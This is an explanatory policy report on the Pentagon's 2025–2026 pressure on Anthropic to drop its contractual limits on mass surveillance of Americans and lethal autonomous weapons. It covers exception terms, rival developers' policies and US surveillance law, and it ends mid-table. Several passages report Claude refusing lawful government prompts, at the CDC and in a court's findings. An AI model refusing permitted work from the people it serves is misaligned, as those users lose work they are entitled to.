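# AI developers' limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons in government contracts, and the pressure to drop them

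## What the restrictions are and how they reach a government user

Anthropic, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, makes Claude, a family of large language models. These programs learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, summarise documents, write code and, when connected to other software, carry out tasks with little supervision. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allows them many uses that it forbids its other customers, but its terms for the Pentagon have always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human oversight. The parties also call these two restrictions "red lines".

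In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War, as the Defense Department has called itself since that September, asked Anthropic to replace its own rules with "any lawful use", which would let the military use Claude for anything the law permits. Anthropic gave up most of its rules but kept the two limiting domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Officials issued an ultimatum in February 2026, followed by supply-chain-risk designations, which are formal findings that a supplier endangers national security systems. Two federal courts have reviewed the designations, which rest on different statutes, and reached opposite results. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case it lost. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

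### Usage policies, and why governments want different ones

A usage policy lists what a customer promises not to do with a developer's models. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, a post on the law-firm blog Wiley Connect, notes that such policies are common among AI vendors. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits anything to Claude, whether they use the app, build on the model, reach it through a cloud provider or reseller, or use another company's product that contains Claude. Anthropic's staff watch for breaches and can warn a user, slow the service down or cut it off.

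The rules cover subjects from drug trafficking to spam, but the relevant ones here are weapons and surveillance. The weapons rules prohibit users from designing or building weapons, and from developing or operating software for targeting, fire control or engagement. The surveillance rules prohibit tracking a person's movements, communications or associations without consent, and the listed examples include facial recognition, predictive policing and battlefield management. The phrases "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare" appear in neither set of rules. For ordinary customers, the general bans already cover both uses and much more. The phrases describe what remained prohibited for the Pentagon after Anthropic relaxed much of the rest.

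Such rules exist partly because the models make mistakes. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit in California, Anthropic explained that a model can state false information with confidence and can answer the same question differently on two occasions. A usage policy is partly a way to warn customers against uses for which nobody has built or tested the model. Anthropic considers other uses harmful however well the model performs. Its objection to autonomous weapons is mostly about reliability. It says Claude cannot do the job responsibly "at least at present", which leaves room for a later model that can. Its objection to mass surveillance would largely apply even to a flawless model, because the company worries most about the speed and scale of the analysis, which Congress could not have imagined when it wrote the surveillance laws.

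Much lawful government work looks like misconduct under rules written for the public. An analyst who reads intercepted foreign messages is monitoring people without their consent, and an officer who plans an air strike with software is using it for targeting. Without special terms, Anthropic's policy would bar an agency from using Claude even to analyse foreign intelligence that the agency had collected lawfully.

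A model's own refusals also cause trouble for government users. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), described a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC was using the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The court saw no sign of malice or even negligence. The D.C. Circuit, which ruled against Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), gave such refusals more weight, noting that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A refusal might be much more serious in a military command than in a health agency that can wait for a fix.

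Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic's executives in February 2026 that the department had many other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. On this view, a supplier has no right to set restrictions, even sensible ones.

Anthropic meets these needs with a government exception, a contract term that relaxes some usage-policy rules for a chosen government customer and leaves the rest in force. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, a public Anthropic support page, gives foreign intelligence analysis as its example.

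### From the developer to the agency

A software company's standard terms can bind a military department because of how procurement law treats commercial technology. Since 1994 Congress has required federal agencies to buy commercially available technology as far as practicable, to save on research, testing and waiting time. Agencies that buy this way traditionally accept the seller's commercial terms and add only the clauses that the law requires or that fit standard commercial practice. This account comes from TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four trade associations filed on Anthropic's side, and their members have an obvious interest in selling on their own terms. The preference for commercial terms also does not require an agency to accept any particular one. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) concedes that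 the department may choose its contractors and negotiate the terms they sign.

Claude has mostly reached the Pentagon through other companies. In November 2024, Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, to offer Claude to intelligence and defence agencies on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Anthropic usually supplies the model to a cloud provider or to a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract with an agency and passes on other firms' products. The provider or contractor then puts the model on a platform that the agency is cleared to use, and the agency's staff work with it there.

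The usage policy reaches users the same way, through a series of contracts. For example, Anthropic's (2024) terms for commercial customers using Claude on Google's cloud incorporate the usage policy by reference, so a customer who accepts the terms also accepts the policy. The customer must then use "reasonable efforts" to hold its own customers and end users to the policy, and must answer reasonable requests for information about compliance. Reasonable efforts don't guarantee compliance, and each additional company in the chain is another whose diligence Anthropic must rely on.

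The Pentagon's arrangement worked the same way. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, it was the department's platform partners that agreed to the version of Anthropic's usage policy governing its work. So if a military user had broken a rule, Anthropic would presumably have had to raise it with the partner first.

Claude also reaches the government through companies that sell to it. TechNet and its co-signatories told the court that many of their members use Claude as a component of what they sell to the government, or as a tool for making it. An agency can therefore depend on Claude without having bought it, and perhaps without knowing. The usage policy formally covers these end users too.

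### Claude Gov and the business before 2026

The Pentagon mostly uses Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for US national security customers with direct feedback from the agencies. They handle classified material better than the commercial models, are stronger in languages the agencies care about and in analysing cybersecurity data, and refuse less. Claude Gov is separate from the government exception, which is a contract term, so a customer's contract could forbid a task that the model would perform. Something closer to the reverse happened at the CDC, where the model refused work that Anthropic was happy to enable.

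The department has used Claude Gov through partner platforms since March 2025. By January 2026 its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but kept the two restrictions.

Anthropic had been preparing for this market since 2023. The company says that in 2024 it became the first leading AI developer to work with the Department of Energy on evaluating a model in a Top Secret environment. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's security agency granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows it to support classified projects. In June 2025 Claude received the highest cloud-security approvals for unclassified government work. The following month the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and in August the General Services Administration,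 which buys for other agencies, agreed to make Claude available to all three branches of government.

The $200 million figure was a ceiling on an agreement for exploratory work, which involved finding uses for Claude in the department and eventually designing a prototype. This was Anthropic's first direct agreement with that office, which gave similar agreements with the same ceiling to three rival developers, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon therefore had alternatives under contract well before the dispute.

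Anthropic differed from other developers in how widely the government already used Claude. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) described Anthropic, which he runs, as the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks, and listed intelligence analysis and simulation among the uses. When it sued in March 2026, Anthropic cited press reports that Claude was the department's most widely used frontier model and the only one on its classified systems. This gave the company some bargaining power, but also gave the Pentagon a reason to dislike depending on a supplier that set conditions.

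### Who asked for the change

Some news reports get the dispute backwards by suggesting that Anthropic introduced new conditions. Metz (2026), in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, wrote that the company "demanded assurances" about surveillance and autonomous weapons and that the government rejected any restrictions. PBS News, in *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, referred to the company's "attempt to impose limits" on its technology.

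The restrictions predated the dispute. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that the Pentagon's usage policy had contained both restrictions "at all times", and that the department told Anthropic to remove them. The D.C. Circuit, which ruled for the government, described the same order of events, with the Pentagon acting after Anthropic "refused to relax contractual prohibitions". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) likewise reports that the department sought "all lawful purposes" and that Anthropic insisted that two areas remain off limits.

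The mistake is understandable, because talks began over a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform, and in a new contract the seller has to ask for any restriction. Anthropic itself wrote of "our two requested safeguards" in its public statement of 26 February 2026. But by then the department had widened its demand to every current and future use of Claude, including uses where the safeguards were already in force.

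It is less clear how firmly the Pentagon had committed itself to the restrictions. Anthropic argues that the department "previously accepted" them. For models supplied through partner platforms, the evidence is that the partners agreed to the terms, the department used Claude under them, and, as far as Anthropic knows, nobody at the department objected.

The order of events shows that the vendor did not change the rules on a military customer in the middle of its work, but the government's case does not depend on that. A customer may accept a term while a product is new and find it unacceptable once operations rely on the product. The D.C. Circuit pointed to a dispute over whether the restrictions covered an ongoing overseas operation, which left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed. Amodei had told the department that he knew of no instance in which the restrictions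 had obstructed a military operation. His statement is compatible with the department's uncertainty, because planners may worry about a refusal even if none has occurred.

### What it would mean for the restrictions to survive

Whether a developer's conditions can survive pressure from a government that buys its models depends on which of four things has to survive, because some can survive without the others.

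- Anthropic keeps the clause in the terms it offers. This requires only that the company be willing to lose the customer.
- The Pentagon stays bound by the clause. Here the company's resolve is not enough, because a department that cancels its contracts and removes Claude from its systems has left the restriction behind along with the model.
- Rival developers keep equivalent clauses. If they do, the department meets similar limits wherever it shops. If they accept any lawful use, Anthropic's refusal mainly decides which company gets the work.
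- Actual use stays within the limits. This is what matters to a person whose data an agency is searching, or who is standing where a weapon is aimed, and it is the hardest to check. Use could stay inside the limits with no clause at all, because a law or the department's own policy forbids the same thing. It could also stray outside them with the clause intact, since Anthropic has no direct view of how the department uses Claude.

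## How the written exceptions for government customers work

One sentence in Anthropic's public usage policy lets the company relax its rules for some government customers. Under it, Anthropic may sign contracts that adapt its restrictions to each customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges that the contract's restrictions and the applicable safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harms that the policy addresses. The sentence is identical in the version that took effect on 6 June 2024 and the version of 12 November 2026, so the dispute with the Pentagon did not change it.

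The sentence gives no agency a right to an exception, and the policy names no outside reviewer or route of appeal. Anthropic's discretion lets it consider factors that a statute would not cover, such as whether a model is good enough for the job. It is also the part officials dislike most, because it lets a supplier decide what an agency may do with a product it has bought.

### What the published exception allows

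As of 17 December 2025, Anthropic's support page about exceptions gave one example of a use the company might allow: foreign intelligence analysis by "carefully selected government entities" in line with the law. An analyst could have Claude translate and summarise messages that an agency already holds, but the example does not extend to gathering new ones. All other restrictions remain, including those on domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation campaigns, malicious cyber operations, and designing or using weapons.

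Because the passage opens with "For example", it can be read in two ways. The five prohibitions may bind every government customer, or they may describe one typical contract, in which case Anthropic could allow another agency more. The second reading better fits the terms that the Pentagon's suppliers later accepted, and the sentence in the usage policy that allows exceptions does not make any prohibition non-negotiable, though most readers would probably assume the first.

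The page also limits exceptions, "at this time", to models at AI Safety Level 2. The levels come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger protections as models become more capable of causing a catastrophe. The limit was presumably meant to avoid loosening the rules on the most powerful models. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 protections, which aim to make a model harder to trick and less likely to help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, according to *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025). Read literally, the page ruled out any exception for a model at that level, and it still did seven months later. The public documents do not show whether the Claude Gov models in military use counted as Level 2 or the published limit did not govern the Pentagon's terms.

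When it decides whether an agency qualifies, Anthropic considers five things:

- how well the models suit the proposed use
- the agency's legal authorities
- the agency's willingness to keep up a dialogue with Anthropic
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes
- how much independent and democratic oversight the agency is under, including legislation and public commitments

The page doesn't give the relative weight of these items or the standard for meeting each one. The item on dialogue is unusual for a software supplier because it makes a continuing relationship part of the test. The Pentagon wanted the term "any lawful use", which would keep only the item on legal authorities. An official could fairly argue that the department tests its own systems and answers to Congress and the courts, so a supplier doesn't need to assess the department's oversight.

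### How the exception changed after 2024

The exception first appeared in Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, a post that was online by late June 2024. The post announced that the models Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet were available to US intelligence agencies and other government users through Amazon's cloud. It justified the exception by saying that foreign intelligence analysis could help combat human trafficking, expose covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warn of military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it.

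The support page keeps the category but drops those illustrations. It adds the five criteria and includes domestic surveillance among the named prohibitions, which in 2024 covered only disinformation, weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. Naming domestic surveillance probably changed the emphasis more than the substance, because the 2024 post had left all other restrictions in force and that month's usage policy already banned tracking people's location or communications without their consent. The support page does not repeat the post's promise to evaluate Anthropic's government partnerships regularly.

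### The looser terms for the Pentagon

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms that the Pentagon's suppliers had accepted by January 2026 went well beyond analysis and covered offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

The change seems to have come from Anthropic's own plans. Axios' *Scoop* (2025), published that October and based on one unnamed source, reported that Anthropic had spent months considering how to widen military use of Claude. Claude was then doing cyber work such as analysing threats, and Anthropic intended to let customers like the Defense Department conduct cyber operations with it, provided a human stayed involved. It also planned to let Claude make recommendations about intelligence, write war-game scenarios and training materials, and run in test environments where agencies could explore future uses. The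 court did not date each permission, so the link to this plan is an inference, but the timing fits. If the inference is right, Anthropic was already loosening its terms at about the time the Pentagon asked it to drop them all.

The table compares the public rules with the two sets of government terms.

| Use | Public usage policy, November 2026 | Published exception, December 2025 | Pentagon suppliers' terms, January 2026 |
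|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence | Forbids tracking people without consent | May allow analysis | Allow analysis and some collection |
| Cyber operations | Forbids breaking into systems without the owner's authorisation | Forbids "malicious" operations | Allow offensive operations |
| Weapons | Forbids design, production, targeting and fire control | Forbids design or use | Forbid lethal autonomous warfare |
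| Surveillance at home | Forbids tracking people without consent | Forbids domestic surveillance | Forbid mass surveillance of Americans |

The clearest gap is in the cyber row. Foreign adversaries don't authorise attacks on their own networks, so the Pentagon's terms must have set aside a rule that the support page appeared to keep. Anthropic could answer that a lawful military operation is not "malicious". That reading is defensible, but a member of the public would be unlikely to guess it.

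In the last two rows, the private terms are narrower than the public ones. "Domestic surveillance" became "mass surveillance of Americans", which by itself doesn't cover watching one particular American. A ban on the design or use of weapons became a ban on lethal autonomous warfare. The court summarised the Pentagon's terms and quoted only a few words, so the terms may have contained other rules on weapons or surveillance. They certainly contained more than the two restrictions, because Anthropic later agreed to give up most of them.

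The support page is a poor guide to what Anthropic has permitted. It describes the company's power to make exceptions and gives one cautious example. Outsiders learned of the permission for offensive cyber operations from a press leak about the company's plans and then from a lawsuit. Confidential terms are normal in commercial contracts, and a military customer has good reasons not to disclose how it uses a model. But this secrecy means that legislators and the public cannot use Anthropic's published rules to check which limits apply to the military.

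### The rewording for law enforcement

Anthropic rewrote its separate rules for police work several times. An early policy, from before June 2024, barred businesses from "covertly tracking, targeting, or surveilling individuals", and its examples included facial recognition and predictive policing. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) let the police of more countries use Claude for a few tasks, such as call-centre support and summarising documents. It also barred every government from using Claude to pick out content to censor.

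The resulting June 2024 text banned "any official local, state or national law enforcement application" but listed exceptions. Police could use Claude for back-office work and for analysing data to find missing persons, including trafficking victims, as long as this did not impair anyone's civil liberties.

In August 2025 Anthropic replaced this wording because, it said, the exceptions had made it hard to tell which uses it permitted. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) described the change as a clarification that "does not change what is allowed or prohibited". Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quoted the new section heading, which referred to "Prohibited Law Enforcement Purposes" and so implies that other purposes are acceptable. By November 2026 a list of forbidden purposes had replaced the general ban on police applications. Anthropic's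 description may be accurate for the uses it had in mind, but police uses that nobody had listed were prohibited by default before the change and are now allowed by default.

The new text took effect on 15 September 2025, and officials were publicly complaining about it within two days. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* that Anthropic had turned down contractors who wanted to use Claude for federal law enforcement work that included surveillance of US citizens. Two senior officials suspected that the company enforced its rules selectively based on its politics and kept its terms vague so that it could interpret them broadly. Anthropic declined to comment.

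The charge of vagueness had some merit. The support page prohibits "domestic surveillance" without defining it. The usage policies of June 2024 and November 2026 do not use the phrase, and rely instead on whether the person has consented. That test protects foreigners as much as Americans, and it also covers much ordinary detective work, since suspects rarely consent to surveillance.

The November 2026 version is more specific and mostly stricter. It forbids using Claude to make or suggest decisions to investigate, charge or arrest someone. It extends the ban on tracking to online activity and personal associations, and to "analysis of previously collected data", which matters when an agency already holds the records or can buy them. It also forbids building surveillance tools for these purposes. But it expressly permits anonymised analysis and legal research by police and courts. Under a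 new general sentence, the policy does not categorically exclude any line of business, so whether a police force may use Claude depends on what it uses Claude for.

The weapons rules grew in a similar way. In June 2024 they covered producing, modifying, designing, marketing and distributing weapons. They did not mention software for targeting or fire control, although the surveillance section already listed battlefield management. The November 2026 rules cover both kinds of software, and also fitting weapons to drones. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) described most of that year's changes as clarifications, informed partly by misuse the company had seen in surveillance and weapons development. Anthropic's public rules on surveillance and weapons therefore became more detailed while the Pentagon was pressing for a contract with no such rules.

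### What other developers' policies say

OpenAI's public policy left governments more room than Anthropic's. In September 2025 it prohibited the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which Albergotti took to imply that police could monitor people legally. Gizmodo wrote more cautiously that the wording might not rule this out. Anthropic's rule depends on the permission of the person being tracked, while a legal authority such as a warrant can satisfy OpenAI's, so OpenAI's rule adds little to what the law already requires of police. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses but continued to forbid customers from using its services to develop or use weapons. The contract it signed with the Pentagon in 2026 has its own wording.

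Google's best-known limits were the pledges in its 2018 AI Principles not to pursue weapons, or surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It dropped both pledges in February 2025 in favor of broader language about human oversight, international law and human rights. No customer had to agree to the change, because the pledges had never been part of a contract.

Meta's exception for its Llama models is the closest parallel to Anthropic's. The policy for Llama, which anyone can download, forbade military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024 Meta announced that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama anyway. xAI had fewer restrictions to relax, since its short 2025 policy banned developing weapons of mass destruction and violating a person's privacy but had no separate rules on government surveillance.

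### Who can change the rules, and with what notice

Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons for government customers are in its usage policy and in contracts, which change in different ways. None of these limits comes from its safety framework. Such frameworks cover what a model can do and what protections a developer must have in place before releasing it, not which customer may use it for which lawful purpose. The only connection between the framework and these limits is the Level 2 limit on the support page.

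Anthropic can change its public usage policy on its own. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists five versions between September 2023 and November 2026. Anthropic gave customers four to five weeks' notice of the major revisions in 2024, 2025 and 2026, but it does not guarantee notice. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, dated 8 December 2026, banned the use of Claude to find new ways of breaking widely used encryption, effective the same day. Codebreaking is a central task of signals intelligence agencies, so the change could matter to the customers who might seek an exception.

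As Rijo points out, the latest major revision also lets Anthropic suspend customers if it suspects a violation, whereas previously it had to learn of one. The revision added a warning as a milder response.

How soon a change to Anthropic's usage policy applies to an existing customer depends on the contract. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers on Google's cloud let the company update the policy, so those customers accepted future versions in advance. For federal agencies that order through Carahsoft, a government reseller, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require notice by email, and a new policy normally doesn't apply until the current order ends. It applies sooner if the agency buys more services in the meantime or if a change in the law requires it.

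An agency that considers an update material can insist on negotiating it. A later clause makes this right unclear, because the agency agrees there that such updates are not material. Under these terms, an agency in the middle of an order could presumably ignore the new rule on encryption for a while. Its staff might still run into the technical filters that Anthropic introduced with the rule, since these apply to all customers of the affected models.

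These terms govern one purchasing route, and Anthropic's agreements with the Pentagon's platform partners may differ. Amendments ordinarily need both parties' signatures, so an agency cannot loosen Anthropic's rules by itself, and Anthropic usually cannot tighten them partway through an order.

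## What counts as domestic surveillance, and what the law already allows

Some mass surveillance of Americans is illegal, but US agencies may lawfully do several things that an ordinary reader would call mass surveillance. Anthropic's restriction, "no mass surveillance of Americans", makes a difference only for those lawful practices. It can sound like the same promise as "any lawful use" because many people assume that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal.

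Suppose a defence agency buys a year of phone-location records for a whole city and has Claude list everyone who regularly visits a particular mosque. If the agency has promised only to obey the law, it can go ahead once its lawyers approve, but if it has also promised not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, it has to explain why this isn't mass surveillance. The law can also change without Anthropic's agreement, through Congress, the courts or the president.

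The talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon broke down over unclassified commercial data about Americans, such as phone locations and web browsing. According to *New York Times* reporting quoted in Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but wanted a binding promise that the department would not use Claude on the commercial data. A court supervises surveillance under the Act, which still picks up some Americans' messages, but the department can use the commercial data without court approval.

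### The Fourth Amendment and records that companies hold

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. An agency generally conducts a search when it intrudes on something a person reasonably expects to keep private. Police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant, which a judge may issue only on probable cause.

For decades the Fourth Amendment gave little protection to records in a company's files. Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case* (2026) traces this to *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), in which the Supreme Court held that people can't expect privacy in information they voluntarily give to others. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to apply it to the location records that phone companies keep. The Court reasoned that people carry their phones almost everywhere,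 so the records reveal visits to doctors and political offices, and that people don't share these records in the usual sense. The ruling covered tracking for a week or more and did not decide whether the same protection applies to shorter periods.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States*, on 29 June 2026, extended the protection to shorter periods. Police investigating a bank robbery had made Google identify phones that were near the bank at the time. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. Six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining such data was a search, however short the period. One of the Court's reasons was that the data let police reconstruct the movements of any number of people with almost no effort, which is close to Anthropic's argument about AI.

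*Chatrie* does not forbid such searches. As an analysis in Lawfare points out, a search only has to be reasonable, and the justices left a lower court to decide whether this one was. Police in the case had also compelled a company to hand over records, so the Court did not decide what rules apply when a company sells its records willingly.

### Section 702 and searches for Americans

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 governs electronic surveillance for foreign intelligence. Ordinarily, a special court must approve each target after finding probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removed the need for individual court approval for targeting foreigners abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the court instead approves a set of procedures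 for up to a year. Intelligence agencies then pick the targets and direct US communications companies to help. They had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a news summary by the anoni.net community.

US intelligence agencies may not use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) to target a U.S. person. FISA's definition of that term covers citizens, permanent residents, most companies incorporated in the United States, and associations with a substantial number of American members, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. But the agencies still collect some of the messages Americans send to foreigners, which they call incidental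 collection. They can then search the collected data for information about a particular American without a warrant.

Since 2024, an FBI employee who searches Section 702 data for a U.S. person has had to write a justification and get a supervisor or lawyer to approve it, and the Justice Department must audit the search within 180 days. ODNI's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* shows that these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Judges disagree about whether the Constitution requires a warrant for them. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* cites a 2019 appeals court opinion and a 2024 district court ruling that support a warrant requirement, while the FISA court has rejected one.

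These safeguards apply when somebody searches for an American. A model that summarises a foreign target's correspondence could report on the Americans in it even if nobody searched for them. It is not obvious how the search rules would apply to such a summary, though other rules limit how agencies keep and share information about U.S. persons.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues because existing court orders remain valid. Those orders run out on 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. After that, the agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, unless Congress restores the law.

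In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to renew Section 702. The government argues that the programme is hard to replace, and claims that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (Michigan Public, 2026). Civil liberties groups replied with a letter opposing the renewal's inclusion in the annual defence bill (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). As of 18 November, congressional negotiators had not decided whether to include it. A Pentagon contract that allows any lawful use could therefore permit less by the spring of 2027, even if its wording stays the same.

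### Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's own rules

Much intelligence collection happens outside FISA, under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, describes the order as a long-standing authority to collect communications outside the United States and says this can incidentally include Americans' data. The FISA court does not approve this collection, and a president can amend the order without Congress. In June two senators asked the administration to draft a new executive order, if necessary, to make up for the loss of Section 702.

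Under Executive Order 12333, each intelligence agency follows guidelines, approved by the Attorney General, for handling information about U.S. persons. The Pentagon's guidelines are in Defense Department Manual 5240.01. The Pentagon's intelligence components may deliberately collect information about a U.S. person only if they need it for an assigned mission and it fits a category listed in the manual. One category is publicly available information, which the manual defines to include anything the public can get by subscription or purchase. Phone-location data that a broker sells to advertisers can therefore count as public, even though the people it tracks have probably never heard of the broker.

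The manual still imposes limits, including the need for a mission and rules on how long a component may keep what it collects. But these are the executive branch's own rules, and it can rewrite them. OpenAI's contract refers to existing Pentagon policies, and Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Nolan that nothing OpenAI had released would stop the department from changing those policies later.

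### Buying the data

ODNI's *Commercially Available Information* defines its subject as data of a type that companies customarily sell, lease or license to the public or to other non-government customers. The definition also covers data that a company voluntarily supplies only to the government. It excludes anything an agency obtains by court order or under a FISA directive. So the same location history may count as commercially available information when an agency buys it, but as the product of a search when police demand it.

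The Pentagon buys such data. According to Transformer, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it purchased bulk smartphone location data and did not believe it needed a warrant, and the NSA confirmed in 2024 that it bought browsing data. Senator Ron Wyden, who exposed several of these programmes, said in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* that the department had bought and analysed "vast amounts" of Americans' data for years. Civilian agencies buy it too. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* describes records that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained through a lawsuit. They contained hundreds of thousands of location points that Customs and Border Protection had bought from the broker Venntel. The ACLU said these were a small fraction of what the agency could get.

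A January 2022 report by the ODNI Senior Advisory Group (2022) to Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, acknowledged how revealing this material is. According to a passage quoted in The Record's *ODNI guidelines for handling commercially available data imminent*, the data for sale covered nearly everyone and was as sensitive as information that agencies could once get only through targeted methods such as wiretaps. The panel also said that an agency might want to buy the data because foreign intelligence services can buy it too. If US agencies abstained, a hostile government could know more than they did about where American soldiers spend their evenings.

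ODNI responded with a policy rather than a ban, the *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024), which sets general principles for all such data and adds rules for the sensitive kinds. Agencies must also catalogue what they buy and how they use it, according to Just Security's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*. The policy leaves each agency flexibility to suit its mission. It has outlasted the change of administration. The U.S. Space Force's *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2026), issued in May, applies it to that service's intelligence work.

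*Chatrie* may eventually limit these purchases. In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) argue that if people keep their privacy rights in location data held by a company, it makes little sense for those rights to vanish when the government buys the data. They still expect the government to keep buying. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for example, has claimed that the Fourth Amendment does not apply to data labelled with an advertising ID instead of a phone number, although buyers can often work out whose phone it is. Few people can challenge a purchase they don't know about, and a lawsuit could take years. *Chatrie* reached the Supreme Court almost seven years after police obtained the warrant.

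At the end of 2026, no federal statute generally bars a Pentagon agency from buying Americans' location or browsing records, and the agency does not need a court's approval first. In the November letter about Section 702, the civil liberties groups were still asking Congress to stop the government from buying personal data from brokers.

### The aggregation argument and the department's reply

Anthropic argues that pieces of lawfully obtained data can be combined into something the law would not have allowed if anyone had foreseen it. A single location point, purchase or web page visit reveals very little, but together such records can show a person's religion, illnesses, debts and friends. Combining them used to take an investigator's time, so agencies generally did it only for people they had some reason to investigate, whereas a model can do it for everyone.

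Amodei told the Pentagon in an email that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. For example, he believes the Constitution would probably allow the government to record every conversation held in public. People couldn't listen to all the recordings, but an AI model could use them to work out the attitudes and loyalties of most citizens.

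The government has accepted part of this argument, and ODNI disagrees with Anthropic more about who should control the danger than about the danger itself. In a statement accompanying its framework, ODNI (2024) wrote that data "often perceived as not especially sensitive on its own" can raise significant privacy concerns when analysts combine it using increasingly sophisticated tools.

Anthropic also raised a more technical concern, that Claude might collect more information about U.S. persons than the user intended. An analyst could then make a lawful request and receive an answer that went beyond what the law allows. Better models might fix this problem, but they would make the aggregation problem worse.

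The department replies that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal and that it does not intend to conduct any. On this view, the restriction adds only a private company's claim to judge the military's conduct.

The first part of the reply is correct if "mass surveillance" means only bulk wiretapping of Americans inside the United States, which would be illegal. The clause would then barely restrict the department. If the phrase also covers buying and analysing records on millions of people, that part of the reply is wrong, because the department's own agencies have bought such records and defended the practice as lawful.

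The statement of intent may be sincere, but it does not bind later officials. It is also hard to reconcile with what Emil Michael, the department's chief negotiator, wrote after the talks failed. He said that Anthropic had tried to stop the department from using "any *PUBLIC* database", and that losing access to publicly available information would hurt military readiness. His description makes the proposed limit sound much wider than the one in the *Times* account, which concerned commercial data. But the department can count bought data as public, so the two sides may have been describing the same clause.

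Michael's objection has some merit. A loosely worded ban on analysing public or commercial data could prohibit work that almost nobody minds, such as checking who owns a parts supplier or whether soldiers' fitness apps reveal the location of a base. Both tasks can involve many Americans' records. A narrower ban on profiling people who have no connection to a military or intelligence task might avoid this problem, but somebody would still have to decide which tasks qualify, and the department does not want Anthropic to make that decision.

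### What it costs to read everyone's records

Anthropic's argument depends on cost. The rough calculation below compares the cost of having human analysts or a model read one year of location and browsing records for one million people. Only the number of location points comes from a published source. The other inputs are assumptions, including the prices, which do not come from any Pentagon contract. Developers price models by the token, which is a word or piece of a word.

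| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Location points per person per day | 720 | U.S. Supreme Court, for Google's Location History |
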